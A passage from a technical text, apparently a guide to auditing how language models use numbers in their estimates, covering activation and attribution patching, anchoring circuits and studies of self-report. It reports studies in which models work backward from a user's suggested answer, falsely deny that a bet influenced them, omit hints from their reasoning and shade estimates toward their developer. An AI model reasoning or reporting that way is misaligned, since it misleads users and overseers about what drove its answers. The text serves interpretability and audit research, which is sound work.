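Activation patching needs a summary of the answer that registers small changes. Researchers usually compare the scores of two candidate answers before the model turns those scores into probabilities. They call the raw scores logits, so the measure is the logit difference:

m = logit(correct answer) − logit(anchor answer)

For the question with a true answer of 27 days and a high anchor of 49, the model favours 27 over 49 by about 20 to 1 if m is 3 under the matched control. If m is 1 under the anchored prompt, the odds fall to 2.7 to 1.

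*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure that an auditor could apply to this question.

1. Write an anchored prompt and a matched control with the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the control and save the output of every attention head and feed-forward block at every position.
3. Run the anchored prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the value saved from the control, and let the later layers compute from there.
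4. Record m. If it rises from 1 to 1.5, restoring that component has closed a quarter of the gap of 2.
5. Repeat for other components, starting with whole layers and then searching the important ones head by head.

Researchers can also copy activations the other way, from the anchored run into the control. Both directions are needed when heads are redundant, just as both removal and insertion are needed when a prompt repeats a figure. If either of two heads is enough to carry the 49 forward, restoring one to its control value changes nothing, but inserting either one's anchored output into the control run shifts the answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested both directions for a user's stated opinion. Copying one layer's activations from a plain prompt into a prompt with the opinion cut a Llama model's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse copy raised agreement to 47%.

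Patching finds only components that respond to differences between the two prompts. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of a model that handle the landmark, but misses parts that respond the same way to both sentences. A control prompt with X's in place of the number lacks both a number and a particular value. Comparing it with the anchored prompt will therefore also pick up components that respond only to the presence of a number. Those components should not appear when the auditor compares a prompt containing $300,000 with one containing $600,000.

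The auditor can then test directly whether a component carries the value by copying its output from other runs into the $600,000 run. If the output from a $900,000 run raises the valuation and the output from a $300,000 run lowers it, the component shows its own dose response. That would be better evidence for premise 2 than the X's can provide.

### A faster approximation

Exact patching takes one run per component per prompt, so patching every attention head in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 2,560 of them, takes 2,560 runs per prompt. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched heads one at a time to study lying and agreement with users, and reports that this became impractical on its hardware for models with 32 billion or more parameters.

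Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus:

estimated effect = gradient of m × (new activation − old activation)

The gradient measures how fast m changes when an activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, the same calculation developers use in training, gives the gradients for all components. After one run of each prompt, the auditor therefore has an estimate for every head.

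The estimate assumes that m keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose m is the square of an activation that patching raises from 1 to 3. The true change in m is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates 2 × 2 = 4. Averaging the slope over the whole path gives 4, and 4 × 2 is the correct 8. A refinement called integrated gradients uses this idea. When researchers apply it to circuits, they usually average over several points between the two prompts' input representations.

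Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the simple estimate's error. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average error on the five most important components was about 20% of the range of true effects on two tasks and 53% on a third, a fact-recall task. Most of the error came from the way later layers respond to the change, so an auditor can't detect it by examining the component alone. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the simple estimate.

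Their remedy adds a term for the curvature of m. In the square example, this term is also 4, which makes the estimate exact. Its size relative to the first estimate, here 4/4 = 1, serves as a warning score. In one small model, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The correction cut Llama's errors on the first two tasks to 4% and 7%, but the error on factual recall was still 49%. None of the tasks involved anchoring, but anchoring questions usually require factual recall. An auditor should therefore use the approximation to make a shortlist, then patch the shortlisted components exactly.

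### Scoring components and scoring connections

An attention head's output is available to every later layer. Suppose one head carries the neighbour's $600,000 forward, a second uses it to set the price, and a third uses it to determine whether the reply mentions the neighbour. Patching the first head changes both the price and the wording. Patching only the connection from the first head to the second isolates the effect on the price. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this finer test for checking whether one component affects the answer directly or through another.

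*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, by Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, compared the two approaches on the 100 multiple-choice questions with a slot machine's number. For each model, they used attribution patching to rank components and, separately, connections. They then tested whether the top-ranked ones reproduced the behavior. To test a circuit C, they kept its activations at their values from the control run and replaced everything else with values from the anchored run. Faithfulness is the share of the gap in m that this recovers:

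faithfulness = [m(C) − m(anchored)] / [m(control) − m(anchored)]

In the 27-day example, m is 3 under the control and 1 under the anchor. If a circuit brings m to 2.6, its faithfulness is 1.6/2, or 0.8. A circuit can also bring m above 3, which gives a faithfulness above 1.

They averaged faithfulness over circuits of different sizes to get a recovery score for each method. Ranking components gave scores between 0.36 and 0.71, and ranking connections gave 0.84 to 0.96. Ranking connections with averaged gradients was the most consistent method, at 0.92 to 0.97. The effect of an irrelevant number therefore seems to depend more on particular connections between components than on a few biased heads.

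The recovery score makes small circuits look better than they are. Random sets of connections mostly score about 0.25, even though they recover almost nothing until the circuit includes nearly the whole model. Circuits with more than half of all connections also account for half of the average. Faithfulness with only the top 5% of connections is more informative. The table gives it with the other results, listing the low anchor before the high anchor.

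| Model | Correlation of m with shift in expected answer | Recovery score, best method | Faithfulness with 5% of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47, 0.73 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.92, 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.29, 0.60 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.89, 1.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33, 0.75 | 0.94, 0.97 | 0.68, 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.34, 0.18 | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.41, 0.86 |

Under low anchors, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a recovery score of 0.92, but its 5% circuit recovers only 41% of the gap. The Qwen circuits recover much more at this size.

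The first column gives the correlation, across questions, between the anchor's effect on m and the shift in the model's expected answer, which is the behavior an auditor cares about. It ranges from 0.18 to 0.75. The match is loose for at least two reasons. The logit difference m ignores the other seven options, so a model that moves from 27 to 33 after reading 49 can change its expected answer without changing m. And if the model is very sure of 27, m can fall from 12 to 8 while the probability of 49 stays below a tenth of a percent. In the tuned Llama model under high anchors, where the correlation is only 0.18, even a perfectly faithful circuit for m would explain little about which estimates move.

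### One circuit for low and high anchors

Within each model, 66 to 71% of the connections in the top 5% for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors. Two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their connections. A circuit of this size found with one kind of anchor also worked on the other, with an average faithfulness between 0.72 and 0.99.

Those averages count any overshoot as a perfect score, and the individual results are less consistent. In the tuned Llama model, the high-anchor circuit recovered 81% of the low-anchor gap, twice as much as the circuit ranked on low anchors. In the tuned Qwen model, the high-anchor circuit recovered 174% of the low-anchor gap, while the low-anchor circuit recovered only 46% of the high-anchor gap. The low and high circuits clearly overlap, but the ranking of individual connections looks noisy.

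The shared connections may respond to the presence of digits rather than carry the number's value in both directions, because both comparisons set a number against a string of X's. For example, if an unexpected number in the first sentence makes the model less sure of the correct answer, m falls under either anchor. Tracing the difference between the low-anchor and high-anchor prompts directly would remove most of this ambiguity.

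Circuits transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, even though the two shared 64 to 66% of their top connections. Under low anchors, the base Qwen model's own circuit recovered 92% of the gap, but the tuned version's circuit recovered only 29%. For the tuned Llama model, using the base version's circuit lowered recovery from 41% to 17%. Transfer was better under high anchors, at 57 to 110%. An auditor who has traced a reference point in one version of a model should therefore trace it again after further training.

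### Early layers or late ones

Huang and colleagues had already traced anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose ten questions that their behavioral tests had classed as anchored, six with a higher-or-lower question and four with an irrelevant number. Huang and colleagues did not compare the anchored prompt with a control. They ran it once normally and once with random noise added to the input representations of selected tokens, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. Then they restored one activation at a time and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities returned to normal:

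recovery = D(normal, noisy) − D(normal, restored)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ but not in which direction an estimate has moved.

Restoring the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower" had an effect only before the middle layers. These tokens mattered no more than the subject of the question, and in the feed-forward blocks they mattered less. The model's earlier answer of "higher" or "lower" had hardly any effect. The irrelevant numbers also mattered less than the subject and rarely had an effect in later layers. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens mainly in the model's early layers.

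This method can't separate the anchoring effect from the anchor token's other effects. Without an unanchored prompt for comparison, a token scores highly if the model needs it to produce the same answer for any reason, including understanding the question. The results are also sensitive to the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in an earlier experiment with this technique, the model still recovered the right completion when the noise was slightly lower.

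Even if the results are correct, they may show only where the model reads the number. Activations at the number's position stop mattering once attention heads have copied the information to later positions, where it can still affect the estimate. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found this sequence in the same Llama model. They gave it multiple-choice science questions that it normally answered correctly and added a user's statement such as "I believe the answer is (B)", which changed its answer to B. They patched the activations at the prompt's last position, one layer at a time, with those from the prompt without the statement. The patch began to restore the right answer at around layer 12 of 32, but the model's answer didn't settle until layer 17.

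The comparison prompt contained no opinion, and its right answer had moved from D to B. Patching in states from that prompt had almost no effect before layer 17, so the states in layers 12 to 16 carried the opinion, not the answer. If anchors work the same way, the model reads the number in its early layers, carries it through the middle layers and applies it later.

The two anchoring studies agree on Llama. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways* also found that the important connections in both Llama models start mostly in early layers, with a sharp drop past the midpoint. In the Qwen models, however, they start mostly in the middle and late layers. The researchers traced all four models the same way, so the method can't explain this difference. Huang and colleagues' conclusion thus seems to hold for Llama but not for language models in general. *CogBias* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that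 depth matters. It reduced several biases by 26 to 32% by adding corrections to a model's activations, and judgment biases needed strong corrections in early layers.

Chen and colleagues' results are also relevant to the T-shirt experiment, in which one message both questioned the model's price and suggested another. In their study, a few early attention heads carried the user's stated answer, and the same heads mattered when the user described that answer without using any of its words. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. Doubt and a suggested number may therefore affect the model through separate mechanisms.

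### Suppressing "anchoring heads"

If particular heads carry the anchor, turning them down should reduce the anchor's effect. 武並, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減*, a Japanese paper on understanding and reducing anchoring. They simulated price negotiations between two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and instructed the seller to open with an anchor. In some runs, they warned the buyer that the seller would do this.

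They looked for heads that attended strongly to the seller's opening price relative to the buyer's own target price, and did so less after the warning. They labelled the ten heads with the largest change "anchoring heads" and reduced each one's output to 1% of its normal strength. They used 128 scenarios to find the heads, 64 to choose these settings and another 130 for the final test.

The buyer scores 1 if it pays its target price, 0 if it pays the highest price it is supposed to accept, and less than 0 if it pays more.

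| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Anchoring seller | Anchoring seller, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.09 | −0.55 | −0.34 |
| Ten random heads suppressed | −0.10 | −0.56 | −0.35 |
| Ten anchoring heads suppressed | −0.03 | −0.42 | −0.26 |

For a buyer with a target of $1,500 and a limit of $2,000, suppressing the anchoring heads would lower the average price from $2,275 to $2,210, which is still well over the limit. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely changed, so the intervention didn't simply damage the model.

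The improvement is small and uncertain. The anchoring seller lowered the buyer's score by 0.46 points when the buyer was unchanged and by 0.39 when its heads were suppressed. Nearly half of the 0.13-point improvement also appeared with an ordinary seller, though this doesn't rule out an effect on anchoring, because an ordinary seller also names an opening price. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so with 130 negotiations in each condition, the improvement is less than two standard errors from zero, ignoring the pairing of scenarios. 武並 and colleagues give no significance test, and they compared the anchoring heads with only one random set. Just warning the buyer helped more than suppressing the heads.

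Choosing heads by their attention may be part of the problem, because a head can attend to a price without passing on anything that changes the answer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reviews a long dispute over whether attention explains behavior, including experiments in which changing the attention weights often had little effect on predictions. Patching the heads first would have identified those whose output affected the price, but it would have taken a lot of compute for a model this size.

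### Working backward from the user's answer

The clearest example of a number traced from a user's message into a calculation is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They gave it a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, in which the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't compute such a cosine directly. In its written working, it gave the cosine as 0.8, which produces the user's answer of 4 when multiplied by 5.

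The written working looks like an ordinary calculation, and 0.8 is plausible because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76. To find out where the 0.8 came from, the researchers built an attribution graph in four stages. An attribution graph is a map of the internal steps that led to one token.

1. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks out of 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is active on only a few inputs, and often on a recognizable concept such as a particular number or "about to write 8". Error terms make up for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.
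2. They ran the problem and kept the attention patterns exactly as they were in the original model.
3. Working back from the 8 in "0.8", they calculated how much each active feature contributed to that token and to the other features.
4. They removed the minor contributions and grouped features with similar meanings.

In the resulting graph, features for the 4 in the user's hint and for dividing by 5 fed a group that represented 4/5 = 0.8, which fed features for writing 8. The 5 came from the problem and from the model's own phrase about multiplying by 5. So the model had worked backward from the user's answer to the cosine that would produce it.

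A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing groups of features in Claude. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the model's steps consistently led to the new one. In a second problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model computed the right value whatever the user suggested.

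Changing the hint would have been enough to show that the answer depended on it, but the graph also shows the intermediate division. An auditor who looked only for numbers copied from the prompt would have missed the connection, because 0.8 doesn't appear there. The graph also distinguishes this case from another in which the model had no hint, claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and apparently guessed the cosine.

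Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are selective. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and here they already had a clear guess about what they would find. Because they kept the attention patterns fixed, their graph can't show why the model attended to the user's answer. A follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series for this research, extends the graphs to cover the causes of attention.

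### When other components compensate

Overwriting one component can change the behavior of others. In a worked example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. Removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. An auditor relying on that test would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

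Backup components are hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backups among the attention heads of GPT-2's smallest version. When the researchers removed heads one at a time, a backup had only a 60% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head. The chance rose to 94% when they first removed the three heads that normally do the job and then measured how much more each remaining head mattered. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of this apparent repair isn't a reaction to the removal, because certain heads already counteract the main ones in the intact model, and removing a main head also removes something they were counteracting.

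An effect can also be spread so widely that no single head matters much. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in language models' mathematical answers. The strongest single attention head had less than 7% of the combined effect of the feed-forward blocks, and changing it corrected none of the errors. The number may therefore still be influencing the estimate even if patching every head separately finds nothing, in which case the auditor should patch whole layers or groups of heads together.

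### From nine options to a free estimate

The auditor can compare two fixed answers to a multiple-choice question, but an open-ended valuation usually doesn't have them. When the neighbour's $600,000 moves the valuation from $450,000 to $520,000, the model never becomes likely to answer $600,000, so the logit difference between $450,000 and $600,000 could miss most of the shift. If the model writes one digit at a time, the auditor could compare its scores for 4 and 5 as the first digit. That would detect this shift but not one from $450,000 to $490,000. The expected value over a list of possible prices is a better measure, but it takes more computation because the model has to score every price on the list.

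Chen and colleagues' free-form test gives some reason to think that multiple-choice results also apply to answers written without options. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same when the model answered trivia questions this way. But the model knew those answers, and the opinion replaced them completely. Nobody has yet shown that the circuits for the slot machine's number also operate when a model writes its own estimate.

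A reasoning model can reach its estimate in its working, before it writes the final answer. In that case, patching at the final answer would mostly find components that copy the result. The auditor has to find the first step that changes with the anchor, like the 0.8 in the cosine example, and trace the model from there.

All of these experiments also require the auditor to choose a number to test. The matched control replaces only that number, so a prompt with ten numbers would need ten comparisons. If the auditor never suspects the $400,000 in the bank's standing instructions, that figure will be the same in both runs, and patching can't reveal its influence. A later section covers methods that try to avoid this problem by reading unknown content from internal states. Without those methods, it makes sense to find the influential numbers first by changing them in the prompt, then trace only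 those for which the auditor still needs to know whether the model is using the value.

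## What the model says about the numbers it used

Premise 3 of the auditor's argument is that the model doesn't disclose its use of the number. The auditor can read the explanation, but whether the model mentions a number and whether that number affects the estimate are separate questions, which gives four cases:

- **Used and mentioned.** The neighbour's $600,000 raises the valuation, and the model cites it.
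- **Used and unmentioned.** The figure raises the valuation, and the explanation covers only floor area and schools.
- **Mentioned and unused.** The model writes that it considered the neighbour's view, but gives the valuation it would have given anyway.
- **Neither.** The figure affects nothing, and the model has nothing to disclose.

An explanation that omits the figure fits two of these cases, and so does one that cites it. *Value Leakage*, by Betley and colleagues, has an example of a model overstating a number's role in its choice. They asked models to pick one of two leisure activities at random and supplied a tool that returned the current time to a millionth of a second. GPT-5.5 called the tool every time, but how often it picked an activity still correlated at 0.53 with its stated preference for that activity, compared with 0.82 without the tool. It often decided how to turn the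 time into a choice only after seeing the time.

A response can also mention a number without disclosing that it influenced the estimate. For example, a response that includes "I'll ignore the neighbour's $600,000" mentions the figure but denies that it was used. The auditor therefore has to measure the figure's effect first, then check whether the response acknowledges it.

### The donation bet

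The main experiment in *Value Leakage* does this for numerical estimates. It uses nine questions whose answers nobody can easily look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes or of left turns on the road from Lisbon to Singapore. The prompt asks for the single most accurate estimate and mentions that the user has a bet with a friend. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second version swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's own median answer without the bet, so if a model ignores the bet, its estimates should favor the good cause half the time. Each model gave 100 answers per question in each version.

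bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means about 90% of their answers triggered the good donation. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the frontier models at 0.16, which means 58% of its answers triggered it. The score averages the two versions, so a general tendency to answer high or low after reading the threshold cancels out.

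Claude Opus 4.7's bias grew during its reasoning. The median first estimates in the two versions differed by 8% of the threshold, and the median last estimates differed by 24%. With a threshold of 30 million, the gap would grow from 2.4 million to 7.2 million.

This can happen even if no single step is obviously wrong. Most models reasoned longer and made more estimates when their first estimate was on the bad side. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to land on either side, and the model stops if its first is on the good side but makes one more if it's on the bad side. It will end on the good side 75% of the time, a bias of 0.5 that comes entirely from the decision to recalculate, since each estimate is unbiased.

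In one unedited reasoning trace from Opus 4.8, the good cause required an answer above 30 million spots. The model multiplied 117,000 giraffes by 250 spots to get 29.25 million, noted that this was close to the threshold, and reconsidered both numbers. It settled on 300 spots per giraffe and answered 35 million. Along the way, it wrote that it should ignore the bet and be honest. The trace suggests that the bet influenced the estimate, but about half of the model's answers would have exceeded 30 million without any bet.

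### A number combined with a preference

The threshold's value can't explain this bias, because the same number raises estimates in one version and lowers them in the other. The promised donation can't explain it alone either, since without a threshold there is no side to favour. The reference point combines a number in the prompt with the model's own preference for one side of it.

The words "good cause" in the prompt could account for the preference, but Betley and colleagues also ran versions in which the two sides of the bet were named charities, with neither called good or bad. The Claude models favoured UNICEF over the Red Cross and Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace. None of the four models tested showed a bias on three other pairs. Nothing in the prompt ranks UNICEF above the Red Cross, so that preference must come from training.

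An auditor who codes only the numbers from the logs could easily miss such a reference point. If a higher estimate helps a good cause in half of the conversations and hurts it in the other half, the two effects can cancel in the regression. The auditor needs a separate variable for the consequences of crossing the threshold or, with access to the model, can keep the threshold fixed and swap the consequences.

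The threshold also seems to act as an ordinary anchor. When Betley and colleagues moved it from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the model's usual answers, Opus 4.8's estimates were usually much higher, even though low estimates helped the good cause in both cases. They call this strong anchoring, but a preference for estimates that help the good cause would produce some of the same pattern. Suppose a model's usual answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and it redraws until it gets one below the threshold. Its answers will average 10 with a threshold of 20, and 40 with a threshold of 80. The anchoring index would be 30/60, or 0.5, even without any pull toward the threshold.

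The unbiased average in this example is 50, so the preference alone can't push answers above 50 when low estimates are the good ones. If answers averaged 60 with the threshold at 80, the number 80 itself would be pulling them up. An auditor could also include the threshold and say that nothing depends on it. Even then, some pull might be reasonable, because people often set a bet near the value they consider most likely.

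### What the models wrote about the bet

To measure disclosure, Betley and colleagues blanked out all the numbers in each model's reasoning and gave the text to another model. This second model classified whether the text contained a statement that the threshold had influenced the estimate, that it might have, or that it had not, or no statement about it at all.

They couldn't tell which answers the bet had influenced, so they worked out the minimum number of false denials. They assumed that influenced answers always land on the good side and that the rest split evenly between the two sides. If 90 of 100 answers land on the good side, then 80 were influenced and 20 were not, and 10 of those 20 landed on the good side by chance. If 70 of the 90 answers on the good side come with a denial, at most 10 of those denials can be true, so at least 60 are false.

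That minimum depends on the assumption. A more cautious count includes only the 40 answers that the bet moved across the threshold, since 50 would have been on the good side anyway. Up to 50 denials could then be true, and at least 20 would be false. An auditor should probably report both figures.

For Claude models, false denials accounted for a large share of the biased answers. The reasoning from Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often contained admissions that they were aiming for the good side. But almost none of the models produced answers that mentioned the influence, so a user who never opened the reasoning would have learned little about the influence from any of them.

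The denials may be sincere. The classification counts a statement such as "I should ignore the threshold" as a denial, and a model might intend to ignore the threshold and fail. Betley and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to detect the threshold's influence by introspection, or that training may have taught them to hide it. Premise 3 holds in either case, because the user doesn't learn of the influence.

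Summaries of the reasoning can make a model look more candid than it was. Betley and colleagues also obtained the raw reasoning for Opus 4.8. It almost always contained a denial of the influence and never an admission, but some of the summaries counted as admissions. The team thinks the summaries added a causal link. For example, a summary might state that the estimate needed another look because it was below the threshold, when the two remarks only appeared near each other in the raw reasoning.

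The sequence of estimates is harder to misread than the model's remarks about bias. When a second model had to detect the influence with the numbers blanked out, it did well on models that admitted the influence and poorly on most Claude models. With the numbers visible, it is trivial to compare the estimate with the threshold. An auditor should therefore read the model's remarks but also extract every intermediate estimate from the reasoning and check which way the estimates drift.

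The system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai cut the bias by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but didn't consistently improve the models' disclosure of the bias that remained.

### Anchor mentions in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

In *An Empirical Study of the Anchoring Effect in LLMs*, the current version of their SynAnchors study, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) looked for anchors in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They found that the anchor was prominent in the reasoning less often on questions where it had little effect. They infer that other information gradually dilutes the anchor as the model reasons.

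A simpler explanation is that when a model doesn't know the answer, it may both discuss the anchor more and depend on it more. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that mentions and anchoring are unrelated within each group. On the easy questions, the model mentions the anchor in its reasoning 20% of the time and is anchored 10% of the time. On the hard ones, the figures are 70% and 50%. Across all the questions, the model will still mention the anchor in 62% of the cases where it is anchored and 38% of the cases where it isn't.

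The way Huang and colleagues counted mentions of the anchor makes this explanation more likely. They had a model classify the reasoning as constrained by the anchor or independent of it, and reasoning that used the anchor only to check an answer counted as independent. One listed sign of being constrained was estimating from the anchor when the model answering the question lacked independent data. Reasoning about a hard question is therefore more likely to count as a mention, almost by definition. The anchored group was also small, at 19 of the 60 higher-or-lower questions and 6 of the 40 with irrelevant numbers.

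If the dilution account is right, more reasoning about the same question should weaken the anchor. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, with five anchoring problems about managers' decisions. The anchor moved the average answer by 16% of the answer scale, and this effect didn't reliably shrink as the models wrote more reasoning. However, five problems are too few to detect a modest decline, and some models barely changed how much they reasoned. GPT-5.1, for example, used about 117 tokens at all three nonzero reasoning limits.

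Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell slightly on all five problems, by an average of 1.5% of the scale (p = 0.057). So mentioning an anchor doesn't by itself seem to strengthen its effect, though restating a number is different from building an estimate around it.

Some evidence favours dilution. In the price negotiations in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, the reasoning model QwQ lost less to an anchoring seller than the Qwen2.5 model it was built from. But QwQ was also trained differently, so longer reasoning may not be the cause. In the donation bet, three Claude Opus models were less biased at the maximum reasoning setting than at the high one. That comparison uses the same model at both settings, but the bet involves a preference as well as a number.

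The difficulty explanation has stronger support on the anchoring side. Bose and Owusu and Feldman found that anchors matter more when a model doesn't know the answer or isn't confident in it. Neither study measured mentions, so the question remains open, but Huang and colleagues' count gives little reason to prefer dilution. A better test would take 100 answers to one question, so that difficulty is constant, and compare those whose reasoning relies on the anchor with those whose reasoning doesn't.

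### How often models disclose hints

Most research on disclosure uses multiple-choice questions instead of estimates. The experimenter adds a hint to the prompt, finds the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

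Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which are probably the closest to a user's suggested price, and 35.5% for consistency hints.

These rates may be somewhat too low. Young reports 41,832 runs, exactly seven per model and question, presumably one without a hint and one with each kind of hint. With a single run per prompt, some answers could switch to the hinted option by chance. The hint would not have influenced those answers, but they would still count as failures to acknowledge it if the model didn't mention it. Repeated runs without the hint would show how often answers switch by chance.

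Hint tests have also become less informative because newer models often ignore the hints. Anthropic reported this for Claude 4 in 2025, and its later system cards no longer include such tests, according to Betley and colleagues. Recent cards describe Claude's reasoning as mostly faithful, yet the same models failed to disclose their bias on most of the *Value Leakage* tasks. A high disclosure rate for one kind of influence is therefore weak evidence about disclosure of another. Disclosure of even a single kind can depend on how the prompt presents it, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) indicates.

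In another task, users asked for the probability that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years and mentioned a company they might invest in. Opus 4.7's estimate was 6.5 percentage points lower when that company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was one of five others. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the number, so readers usually couldn't tell from the disclaimer whether the estimate was biased or in which direction.

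### The case for asking the model

Despite all this, self-report has two advantages that no other method can match. First, asking the model which numbers it used takes only one answer, whereas testing every combination of ten numbers took 4,096 in the earlier example. Second, an auditor who has only logs can still use self-report, because the explanations are already in them.

Second, a transcript can reveal something the auditor would never have thought to test. In one donation-bet transcript, Qwen3.6 had a threshold of 16.5 million spots and assumed there were 140,000 giraffes. It calculated a break-even point of 118 spots per giraffe, then wrote that 118 was too low and 180 was safer. Because 118 doesn't appear in the prompt, an auditor who only varied the prompt's numbers would not have found it. Once the model has written it down, the auditor can change the threshold and check whether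 the assumed number of spots per giraffe moves with it.

A model's written reasoning may also be useful on harder problems. If the model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, whatever influences the answer may have to pass through those steps. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), whose lead author, Harry Mayne, also worked on *Value Leakage*, argues that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behavior. That can be true even if models falsely deny using a number, because an explanation can predict most of a model's behavior and still omit that number.

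If the auditor uses the model's self-report only to find candidates, a number wrongly included in it leads to one unnecessary test. An omitted number leaves the auditor no worse off than before, provided the auditor doesn't treat the omission as proof that the number had no effect. That inference would have been wrong in the cosine problem, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's working looked like an ordinary calculation but had started from the user's answer.

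The timing of the question matters too. Asking the model to list its influences before it answers changes the context, which may change the estimate. Asking afterwards doesn't affect the estimate, but the model may then guess from the transcript as any reader would. The auditor can check for this by giving the same transcript to a different model. If both name the same numbers, the first model's report may contain no special knowledge of how it reached the estimate. Some researchers have also checked self-reports against weights they had trained into the model.

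## Searching for unlisted reference points and testing the methods on planted ones

Auditors use regression, prompt changes and patching to test numbers they already suspect, so these methods can miss a figure like the $400,000 in the bank's standing instructions. To find unsuspected numbers, an auditor can mask each part of the context, have a language model propose features to test, or try to read unexpected content from the model's internal states. Each method produces many candidates, and some will look influential by chance. A search can also miss reference points, and the auditor can measure how many it misses only on a model where it is already known which numbers the estimates depend on.

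### Masking the whole context

A script can list every string of digits in a prompt, including the instructions and attachments. The auditor can then delete or change each one, whether or not it seems relevant, or mask random subsets and fit a regression. Both methods usually take more runs for longer prompts. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of deleting each token with a number of runs that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

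Their method gives each token a deletion setting from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted), with intermediate values partly blocking attention to that token. The output can be any single number computed from the model, so an auditor could use the expected valuation. As in attribution patching, one backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every setting, but the slope describes only the effect of small changes. To estimate the effect of full deletion, the method also computes how the slopes change along random combinations of settings. It then fully deletes the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many runs.

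The proof assumes that the corrections for curvature shrink quickly from one order to the next. Liaw and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and tried the method on a small retrieval task. An auditor needs the model's weights to use the method, and each run takes more computation than an ordinary one.

Deleting one item at a time also misses the influence of repeated information. Trinh and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with the passage that one attribution method ranked first. When it was the only passage in the prompt, it recovered 46% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing it from the full context lost only 6%, presumably because other passages contained the same information. Liaw and colleagues' method can also delete known copies together.

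### Two hundred tests and ten false findings

Suppose a prompt and its attachments contain 200 numbers, none of which affects the valuation. If the auditor changes each one and tests for a difference at the 5% level, about ten will appear to matter. The chance of at least one false finding is over 99.99% if the tests are independent.

If there are also ten numbers that do matter, each with an 80% chance of detection, the auditor will report about 18 reference points, ten of them false.

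The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here 210, so a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.00024. The chance of even one false finding is then at most 5%, but the chance of detecting each real reference point falls from 80% to about 19%. Raising it back to 80% would take 2.6 times as many answers per number.

A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. The standard procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

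p(k) ≤ 0.05·k/210

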